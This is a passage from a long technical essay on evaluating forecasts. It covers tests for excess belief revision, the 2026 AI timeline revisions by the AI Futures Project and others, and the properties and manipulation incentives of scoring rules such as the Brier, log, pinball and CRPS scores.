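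A single series of credences is weak evidence that a forecaster is updating badly unless its movement is extreme. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum of squared changes in credence has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, or about eight moves between 30% and 70%. Too little movement is even harder to detect. A forecaster who is waiting for a politician to make a mistake before an election could properly go from 50% to 100% in hundreds of tiny steps, which would give a total close to zero.

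The benchmark works only for probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that there is no such benchmark for a series of expected values unless one knows how uncertain the forecaster was. So nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a jump from 24 to over 100 hours was excessive. A test would have been possible if the forecaster had stated credences on "over 24 hours" and "over 100 hours" in January and again in March.

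### How people revise in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probabilities from the same forecasting tournament, given by 3,408 people on 291 events between 2011 and 2014. They added the outcome to the end of each series of forecasts. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Excess movement was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless typing or rounding is unlikely to explain the result, because the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%.

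For comparison, the win probabilities calculated by a baseball website's formula moved about 7% too little, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much.

Atanasov and colleagues studied which revision habits are associated with accuracy. They took 515 forecasters who had worked alone on 481 questions and split them at the medians for how often they revised (1.6 forecasts per question) and by how much (19 percentage points per revision). To avoid circular results, they sorted people on one half of the questions and scored them on the other half. The table shows Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

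| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

The study contains good evidence against making revisions smaller. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got worse by up to 4%, while revisions 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who revised frequently started no better than others and improved as the question went on.

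Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, but a number can stay the same for good reasons. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but the February results then made 10% look about right again.

The two studies seem to disagree, since one finds too much movement and the other finds that slightly larger revisions would have helped. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a plausible way to reconcile them. It found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster could then revise too much in response to a stream of minor news and too little when something decisive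 happens. The 12-hour estimate, with its ratio of 1.3 between the two growth rates, is the kind of weak evidence that people tend to overrate.

Copying the tournament's best forecasters too closely could also be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where information arrives in a few large pieces, as it does in drug trials. METR's results also arrive this way, so after six months without a new figure, one publication could justify moving a credence by 40 percentage points.

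### The AI Futures Project in 2026

During the year, the AI Futures Project published three revisions of its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. The milestones were not the same in every revision. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the equivalent for the company's whole research staff, measured against the best human researchers working without AI.

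| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors expected it in 2027; in August Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given even odds of it before 2029 |

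The spring revision was partly a response to METR's faster trend. The AI Futures Project also reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The same model therefore brought the forecast forward twice, once by making progress look faster and once by making the goal look closer. This would be double counting if the model seemed impressive mainly because of its measured horizon, but it isn't necessarily, since a model can be more useful than its horizon suggests.

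In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two new ways of estimating how far away the Automated Coder was, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from METR's time horizons, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, they changed those forecasts drastically. All three methods had fed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in the rest of the model.

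The November revision began with METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive forecast their model had produced in August, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They wrote that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons without settling on one.

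One of their methods for the new forecast applies Bayes' rule without a formula. They kept only the old model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year is slower than in most of the futures that had passed the first filter. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

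A filter like this relies on the model's rarest futures, which is a problem when the model has just failed. It can also give too much weight to an uncertain observation. METR's range for the total speedup was 1.3 to 3, and much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would be six times as likely to publish such an estimate if AI's contribution were 1.7 or more than if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the old model would then raise their credence in a contribution that large from 4% (odds of 0.042) to 20% (odds of 0.25), and would still think the estimate was probably too high.

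Few people should trust a model that much. If METR's estimate is right, the odds favouring a rival model that had given the same speedup 20% over the old model would rise at least fivefold. So the surprise should have reduced confidence in both METR's estimate and the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model and wrote "if they're right" about METR, but their forecasts moved most of the way towards taking the estimate at face value.

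### Repeated moves in one direction

All three of the project's 2026 revisions moved its dates earlier. Cotra's March post was titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the same spring, raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. If forecasters can't expect in advance to revise their probabilities upwards, a long run of upward revisions looks like bias.

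In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt revisited arguments that AI might reach an 8-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours, and progress had been a little faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. These results were a reason to lower credences in very fast progress.

Runs in one direction are also common among forecasters who make no mistakes. In another example from Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster starts at 50% and receives signals that are right three times out of four. A first signal for YES takes the credence to 75%. The next signal then has a 5/8 chance of pointing the same way, which takes the credence to 90%, and a 3/8 chance of taking it back to 50%. Two moves in the same direction are therefore likelier than a reversal. The average revision is still zero, because the reversal is larger:

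5/8 × 15 − 3/8 × 25 = 0 percentage points

AI forecasts have this structure because every new model's horizon depends on the same unknown growth rate. If growth is faster than people thought, each release will tend to raise their credences until they have learned the rate. They could not have known in advance that their credences would rise rather than fall.

Forecasters' revisions are linked too. Mowshowitz noted that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines. If ten forecasters revise upwards after reading the same report, their revisions are closer to one observation than to ten. A reader who looks only at questions that resolved YES will also see credences rise on all of them, because every credence had to end at 1.

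The rule about expected revisions applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, its median date is about three years away now and, if nothing happens, will still be about three years away next year. The date therefore slips steadily even when the forecast is unbiased. A median date can also move earlier without any bias. The Redwood Research post explains that its dates were late partly because many things might turn out to be slow. Progress that merely matched the author's median expectation would have ruled out some of the slow cases and moved the dates earlier.

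None of this shows that the forecasters were unbiased. A forecaster whose estimates have been too low several times should ask whether the next upward revision is also predictable and, if so, make it now. The Redwood Research author did something like this. When Claude Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI coding model beat expectations, the author treated it as ordinary variation. When Claude Opus 4.6 beat them again, the author concluded that the expectations were too low. Raising the credence from 15% to just under 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is modest for that much evidence.

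The proper test for bias in one direction is to average the signed revisions over many independent questions. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, forecasters began at 60% when the right credence was 50%, then handled all later evidence correctly. With 100 questions, a test of the average revision detected the bias 52% of the time. The test based on squared revisions detected it 6% of the time, about its false-alarm rate. A steady bias of 10 percentage points can therefore easily go undetected over 100 independent questions, and the AI revisions of 2026 covered only a handful of closely linked ones.

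## Which score should one credence receive?

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report their actual credence. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Most of the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. If the event happens, the loss is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the loss is q². The expected loss is

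p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the second term, which is 0.22 for p = 0.34, the traders' early credence in "over 24 hours". Small mistakes add little to the expected loss. Reporting 0.44 instead of 0.34 adds 0.01, while reporting 0.84 adds 0.25.

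Atanasov and colleagues add the squared errors for YES and NO, so their scores range from 0 to 2 and are double the usual ones. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

### Rules that reward exaggeration

It seems more natural to charge forecasters the plain distance between credence and outcome, without squaring it. But the expected loss is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

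Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p, reports q, and loses the absolute difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is below one half, the expected loss grows with q, so the best report is 0. A forecaster who believes 34% expects to lose 0.45 by reporting 34% and only 0.34 by reporting 0. If p is above one half, the best report is 1. The rule therefore pushes forecasters to claim certainty.

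Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a score can reward the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened, and higher is better. Someone who gives 17% to rolling a six averages 0.72, and someone who gives 5% averages 0.80, although 17% is the right answer.

Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% neither punishes nor rewards honesty, because 51% and 99% count the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class this rule as proper but not strictly proper. It is nearly useless for a threshold like "over 50 hours", because almost everybody gives it a probability below 50%.

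### Brier score or log score

The other common rule is the log score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the log score is strictly proper too. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes:

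| Credence | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.490 | 1.20 | 0.0900 | 0.357 |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.01 does 9% worse than one who said 0.05 under the Brier score, but 54% worse under the log score. A forecaster who said 0 gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

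The best argument for the log score is that it measures evidence. In the earlier example, where a YES favoured a credence of 0.6 over one of 0.3 by a factor of two, the log scores differ by ln 2, or 0.69. Over many unrelated questions, the differences add up to the logarithm of the combined factor. The Brier score has no such interpretation. Metaculus gives a more practical reason. It wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive.

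The main argument against the log score is its unlimited penalty. A single infinite score would wipe out a record of a thousand good forecasts, even if the forecaster had only mistyped a number or misread the resolution criteria. The penalty is arguably fair when someone really meant to call an event impossible and it then happened. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only credences from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, which caps the log score at 6.9. Even within these limits, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

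There is also a way to derive both scores from the decisions people make with a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs c and prevents a loss of 1. A company should pay for it if its credence in the loss is above c. If the event happens and the company's credence q was below c, it has lost 1 − c more than it needed to. Averaged over all costs from 0 to 1, the avoidable loss is

∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2

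which is half the Brier score. If each cost instead gets a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the integral becomes −ln q, the log score. The same weights also give the right scores when the event doesn't happen. Gneiting and Raftery present this as a case of a general theorem by Schervish, in which every proper rule for yes/no questions (under mild conditions) corresponds to some set of weights on decisions.

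The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent, while the log score puts most of its weight on precautions that are either very cheap or almost as expensive as the loss. The log score therefore better suits someone deciding whether to buy cheap protection against a disaster, who needs to know whether the disaster's probability is 1% or 0.01%.

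### When the choice changes the ranking

On a single yes/no question, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best score to whoever put the highest probability on the actual outcome. The choice among these rules can change rankings only when scores from several questions are added up.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unlikely statements about AI a 1% probability, another gives each 12%, and one of the statements comes true.

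| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on each | 0.049 | 0.240 |
| 12% on each | 0.052 | 0.227 |

The actual frequency was 5%. The first forecaster missed it by 4 percentage points and the second by 7, so the first wins on the Brier score. But the first forecaster's credence was too low by a factor of 5, while the second's was too high by a factor of only 2.4, so the second wins on the log score.

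The Brier score also gives little credit for skill at forecasting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another says 5% on all the rare-event questions but lowers the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, for a better average of about 0.10. Switching to the log score doesn't necessarily reverse this ranking. If the second forecaster gets 0.15 by giving well-calibrated credences of 18% and 82%, that forecaster still does slightly better, with an average log score of 0.338 against 0.347 for the first.

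Which forecaster ranks first can depend on the scoring rule, even when the forecasters are nearly equal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open AI model to forecast news events, each with a different proper rule as its reward. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score. The log-trained copy did better on the log score, with 0.513 against 0.519. The gaps are tiny and the main comparison used one training run per rule, so this is weak evidence about how to train a forecaster, but it is a good reason not to read much into a narrow lead on either score.

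With more than two possible answers, the rules can rank the same two forecasts differently on a single question. Suppose one trader, given Manifold's ten ranges for the doubling time, puts 40% on the correct range and 60% on a single wrong one, while another puts 35% on the correct range and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The first trader gets the better log score, which depends only on the probability of the correct range. The second gets a much better Brier score (0.47 against 0.72), because that score adds up the squared errors on all ten ranges and so penalizes a large probability on one wrong answer.

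### Numerical forecasts

A forecaster who gives percentiles instead of a credence needs a different rule. The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. If the forecaster reports r as the quantile at level a (0.8 for the 80th percentile) and the outcome is x, the loss is

a · (x − r) if x is above r
(1 − a) · (r − x) if x is below r

For an 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for each hour the report is too low and 0.2 for each hour it is too high. Raising the report slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.8 per hour if the outcome is above the report and increases it by 0.2 per hour if the outcome is below. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the outcome has an 80% chance of being below the report, which is what an 80th percentile means.

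Cotra's January quantiles for the time horizon were 15, 24 and 40 hours. For an illustrative outcome of 27 hours, the losses are

0.2 × (27 − 15) = 2.4
0.5 × (27 − 24) = 1.5
0.2 × (40 − 27) = 2.6

which add up to 6.5 hours. The first and last add up to 5, a fifth of the distance between 15 and 40, and would do so for any outcome in that range. Outside it, every hour of overshoot adds a full hour, so at 50 hours they would total 15. Forecasters therefore pay for wide ranges, but they pay much more for missing the outcome by a long way.

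The same forecast can also be scored in doublings by first taking the base-2 logarithm of every number. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the pinball loss remains proper after any such increasing transformation, but the ranking of forecasters can still change. In the table, the second forecaster is invented and the outcome is again 27 hours.

| Forecast | 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles | Loss in hours | Loss in doublings |
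|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15, 24, 40 | 6.5 | 0.37 |
| Invented rival | 20, 30, 50 | 7.5 | 0.34 |

Cotra scores better than the rival when distances are measured in hours, but worse when they are measured in doublings. In hours, the upper end matters more, because their 80th percentiles (40 and 50 hours) are 10 hours apart and their 20th percentiles (15 and 20 hours) are only 5 apart. In doublings, the lower end matters more, because the distance from 15 to 20 is 0.42 and the distance from 40 to 50 is 0.32.

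Doublings are the better unit for a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, because forecasting half the true value is about the same mistake whether the outcome is 10 hours or 100. If errors were scored in hours, the year with the longest horizons would dominate a forecaster's record. Both units are legitimate, so the organizer has to choose one before the outcome is known.

Someone who gives a whole probability distribution can receive the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) attributes to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. It asks, for every possible threshold y, what Brier score the forecast would have received on whether the outcome is at or below y, and adds them all up:

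CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[x ≤ y])² dy

F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of at most y, and the bracket is 1 if the outcome x was at most y and 0 otherwise. Applying the Brier score to Manifold's eighteen thresholds gives a rough version of this. Whether the range is measured in hours or doublings determines how closely the thresholds are spaced, and so how much each part of the range counts.

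For a bell curve with centre m and spread s, the integral has an exact solution. With z = (x − m)/s, and with φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) for the area below z, it is

CRPS = s · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

The curve fitted to Cotra's percentiles has a centre of 4.58 doublings and a spread of 0.84, and it scores 0.21 doublings for an outcome of 27 hours. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome. A single-number forecast of 24 hours would have scored 0.17, slightly better than the full curve. But if the outcome had been 48 hours, that forecast would have scored 1.00 and the curve 0.63.

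The log score also has a version for distributions, the negative logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome. Metaculus uses this version, which ignores how much probability the forecaster placed near the outcome. In a survey, many users found that counterintuitive. The CRPS gives credit for probability near the outcome, but it can give a poor score to a forecast with two peaks. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% each to exactly 16 hours and exactly 43 hours, because they can't tell which trend will continue, and the outcome is 43. Their CRPS is 0.25 × 27, or 6.75 hours. Another forecaster who was certain of 37 hours gets a better (lower) score of 6 hours, despite having ruled out the actual outcome. I would use the log score, with a limit on the penalty, for forecasts that deliberately combine two scenarios.

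### Scores relative to a baseline or to other people

A Brier score of 0.15 is poor if every question was about whether the Sun would rise, and excellent if they were all about close elections. Relative scores are meant to remove this effect of question difficulty.

Metaculus publishes two, both made from log scores and both higher for better forecasts. The baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who knows nothing and gives every answer the same probability. According to Metaculus, the formula for a yes/no question is

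100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability given to what happened. A credence of 50% always scores 0, certainty in the right answer would score 100, and the worst score the site allows is −897. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's ln p and the average ln p of everyone else on the question. For three invented forecasters on a question that resolves YES, the scores are:

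| Credence | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −74 | −60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +16 |
| 0.6 | +26 | +44 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The forecaster who said 50% learned nothing from the baseline score but did better than the other two did on average.

A market price can also serve as the comparison. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 1,367 events and used prediction market prices as a reference forecaster. The market price is a much harder baseline to beat than 50%, since a model can beat it only if its forecast captures something the traders missed.

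Subtracting somebody else's score keeps a rule proper, because the forecaster can't change the number being subtracted, but dividing by that score usually makes the rule improper. Suppose a site divides each Brier score by the score of a reference forecast of 10%. The reference forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so an error after a NO counts 81 times as much as an equal error after a YES. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would do best by reporting about 0.1%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores, which divide by a reference score, are generally improper. For the usual skill score, which divides averages over many questions, the advantage from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent questions grows.

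Relative scores also affect which questions people choose. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should avoid every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because answering would make their average worse. A peer score removes most of this problem, but a forecaster who averages +20 still has a reason to skip a question on which they expect +5.

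Adding up scores instead of averaging them can reward people for answering questions they know nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, when the total compares people with the crowd's average Brier score, someone who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average credence instead of leaving the question blank. As a compromise, Metaculus averages scores in its peer rankings but adds zeros to any record of fewer than 40 questions until it reaches 40. Without the added zeros, the people at the top of its trial rankings had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky.

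### Prizes for first place

A proper rule makes honesty the best way to get a good expected score. It doesn't make honesty the best way to win.

Suppose you and ten rivals enter a one-question contest, and all of you think the chance is 50%. If everyone says 50%, all eleven tie, and a random draw gives you one chance in eleven of the prize. If you say 100% while the others say 50%, you win outright half the time. Your expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.5, but the prize doesn't depend on your expected score.

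Sempere and Lawsen simulated larger contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the correct distribution for each of five numerical questions competed with 30 less skilled people. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled people who answered honestly. Some much less skilled forecasters, whose large errors were occasionally in the right direction, also reached the top five more often than the skilled, honest ones.

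The incentive is stronger when one hidden fact affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a series of coin flips in which a hidden coin has already set the chance of heads at either 2/3 for every flip or 1/3 for every flip. An honest forecaster says 1/2 every time and averages a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. Someone who guesses the hidden coin and forecasts accordingly averages 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. In a long contest, the honest forecaster will therefore almost certainly lose to one of the two possible guessers, although both have a worse expected score at the start.

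In contests about AI, the pace of progress affects almost every question, so an entrant who wants to win should pick fast or slow progress and answer everything as if that pace were certain. The winner may then be the person who made the luckiest guess about the pace, and copying that person's confidence the following year would be a mistake.

More questions help if they are unrelated. In the simulations with numerical questions, the benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that even a small improvement in the expected score raises the chance of winning.

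Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Metaculus calls this essentially proper for a large number of independent questions. A forecaster gains something from taking risks, because the average of a squared total is the square of its average plus its variance. With n independent questions, the squared average grows with n² and the variance only with n, so the gain soon becomes negligible. The gain isn't negligible with twenty questions that all depend on METR's next figure, but Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions, which should help.

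### Wrongly recorded outcomes

So far the outcome has always been correct. Suppose instead that a platform records 5% of outcomes the wrong way round, at random. A forecaster who believes an event has a 95% chance should expect the record to show YES with probability

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The score depends on the record, so the best report is 90.5%. For an error rate e and a credence p, Paleka and colleagues give the general formula

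e + (1 − 2e)p

If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster should never report less than 5% or more than 95%, however sure they are. The scoring rule is still proper for the recorded outcome, but forecasters no longer get the best expected score by reporting their credence in the event itself.

Ignoring such errors can hurt a forecaster much more under the log score than under the Brier score. Someone who reports 95% instead of 90.5% adds only 0.002 to their expected Brier score and 0.017 to their expected log score. Someone who is 99.9% sure and says so still adds only 0.002 to their expected Brier score but adds 0.15 to their expected log score, which is most of what they could have hoped to gain over a more cautious forecaster. If a platform often makes mistakes, that is a good reason to prefer the Brier score.

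An error rate of 5% is high but not absurd. Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1–5% for questions that an AI system resolved by searching the web. Metaculus can change a resolution after discovering a mistake, which removes some errors.

Noise in METR's measurements can make its figure inaccurate, but a question about that figure still resolves correctly. A forecaster who has already included that noise in the spread shouldn't adjust for it again by moving the credence towards 50%.

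## How should a credence that changed over time be scored?

Suppose someone gives "over 24 hours" a credence of 0.3 for the first nine months of the year and 0.9 for the last three, and the question resolves YES on 31 December. The Brier score depends on which credence the scorer uses.

| Credence scored | Brier score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | How well could this person see a year ahead? |
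| On a preset date, 1 July | 0.49 | How well did they use what everyone could know by then? |
| Last | 0.01 | Had they followed the news by the end? |
| Average over the year | 0.37 | How good was their credence on a typical day? |

Suppose someone holds a credence of 0.3 from January through September and 0.9 from October through December, and the question resolves yes at the end of the year. Their Brier score is 0.49 for the first nine months and 0.01 for the last three, so the time average is 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.37. Someone who moved from 0.3 to 0.9 at the start of July would have the same first and last scores but a better time average, 0.25. The scorer should average the scores, not the credences. The average credence in the first case is 0.45, which has a Brier score of only 0.30, so averaging the credences gives anyone who changed their mind too good a score.

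*Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and came earlier than other good ones. For example, an estimate of next year's industry sales that is within 1% is better if made 365 days before publication than 5 days before. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced time averaging to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible. Its drawback is that a last-minute forecast hardly counts, and the site considered basing part of the score on the final forecast.

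A time average doesn't show whether a forecaster was slow to update or had no evidence to act on. If nothing informative happened before October, 0.37 may have been the best anyone could do. Comparing people over the same days, as a peer score does, largely solves this. Scoring the forecast each person holds on a preset date is simpler and also compares everyone at the same time. Metaculus calls this a spot score and by default takes it when the site first reveals the crowd's forecast, so nobody can do well by copying the crowd.

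### Questions that can end early

A threshold question can resolve YES on any day but NO only at its deadline. On 8 May, METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview met the condition of Manifold's question about a 3-hour horizon at 80% success. That question couldn't have resolved NO until the end of December. A question about the doubling time in 2026 can't resolve early either way, because one more record in December could change the fitted line.

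Because of this asymmetry, scoring only the last credence rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A credence entered in March will be the last one only if the event happens before the forecaster's next revision, in which case the answer is YES. The best strategy is therefore to report 100% every day until just before the deadline, then report an honest credence.

Averaging over the days a question stayed open has a milder version of the same fault. Good Judgment Open, a site that grew out of the work of Tetlock's tournament team, averages a forecaster's Brier scores over the days on which they had an active forecast, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The site generally closes a question about an event "before" some date as soon as the event happens.

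Sempere and Lawsen prove that the method doesn't reward honesty. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a one-year question opens, and otherwise won't happen at all. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0 from then on. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

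0.1 · (1 − q)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · q²

which is lowest, and therefore best, at

q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 2/52) ≈ 0.74

A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74% to get the best expected score. The distortion is smaller when the risky period is longer. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, and can only happen halfway between the question's opening and its scheduled close, the best report for the first half is 75%.

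Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. The crowd on Good Judgment Open gave high early probabilities to Thailand's prime minister leaving office by April 2021. Sempere and Lawsen thought these were too high, though they doubted that anyone was exaggerating on purpose. Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told them it had pointed out the flaw during the original tournament, but other participants had voted not to fix it. Augenblick and Rabin's data on revisions come from that tournament, so the scoring rule may have caused some of the excess movement they found.

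The remedy is to fix the weight of every day in advance. If a question resolves early, Metaculus still divides by its scheduled length and enters a score of 0 for the remaining days. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whatever happens, the expected score becomes

(2/52) · [0.1 · (1 − q)² + 0.9 · q²]

and the best report is 10%. In effect, each day is a separate question with its own proper score. Forecasters often find the result disappointing. On Metaculus's baseline score, where higher is better, a credence of 80% earns +68 if the answer is YES. If a one-year question resolves YES after three months, someone who said 80% throughout gets only +17.

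Metaculus also gives a 0 for days before a person's first forecast. In its example of a five-day question that resolves YES, someone enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. People can also withdraw a forecast, after which they stop collecting scores but keep the ones they have. Giving a 0 for days without a forecast would not work with a plain Brier score, because 0 is the best possible score and not forecasting would be the surest way to get it.

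A platform can undo all this by retroactively moving a question's closing date. Forecasters often like this because they avoid the zeros. Metaculus allows it only if the timing of the event is unrelated to the outcome. A question about which figure METR will publish for a particular model might qualify, but a question about whether any model will pass a 24-hour time horizon by December would not.

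Even a proper score can't make people care equally about points they will receive next month and points they will receive in five years. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue a big technology company. A YES would bring many points soon, the forecaster wrote, but a NO could come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, calculated the best report for such a person under the Brier score. If p is the credence in YES, e is the chance of an early YES, and early points are worth 1 + r times as much as late ones, it is

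(p + e · r) / (1 + e · r)

In one example, Alice leads a best-of-three match 1–0. If the players are equally good, she has a 75% chance of winning the match and a 50% chance of winning it in the next game. A forecaster who values forecasting points earned early 10% more than later ones does best to report 76%, and one who values them twice as much does best to report 83%. If the question were whether her opponent will win, only a NO could come early, so the forecaster would do best to report too low a probability. In data from a Metaculus tournament, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that people respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance that events like Alice's win will happen early.

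### What resolved questions leave out

Someone who reviews their record before every deadline has passed will see too many events that happened early. Suppose 100 two-year questions each have a 50% chance of YES, and that the risk is constant over time. The chance that an event doesn't happen in the first year is √0.5, or 71%. About 29 questions therefore resolve in the first year, and all of them are YES. A forecaster who gave every question the correct credence of 50% now seems to have been much too low, and a rival who said 80% seems much better:

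| Credence on every question | Brier score after one year, resolved questions only | Brier score after two years, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The same thing is happening to forecasts of METR's record. If the judge of Manifold's ladder accepts the November figure of 27 hours, all twelve thresholds up to 24 hours have been passed, but the other six can't resolve NO until the end of the year. In early February traders gave the twelve an average of 68%, so on those thresholds alone the prices were 32 percentage points too low. If the other six all resolve NO, the prices will have been 16 points too low on average across the whole ladder.

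Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecaster's credences still seemed too low at every review until the last scheduled date had passed. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of YES among questions with the same forecast by 1.47 percentage points. This error is small, but only 1.7% of the questions caused it, and a new forecasting record with many long-term questions could have a much larger one.

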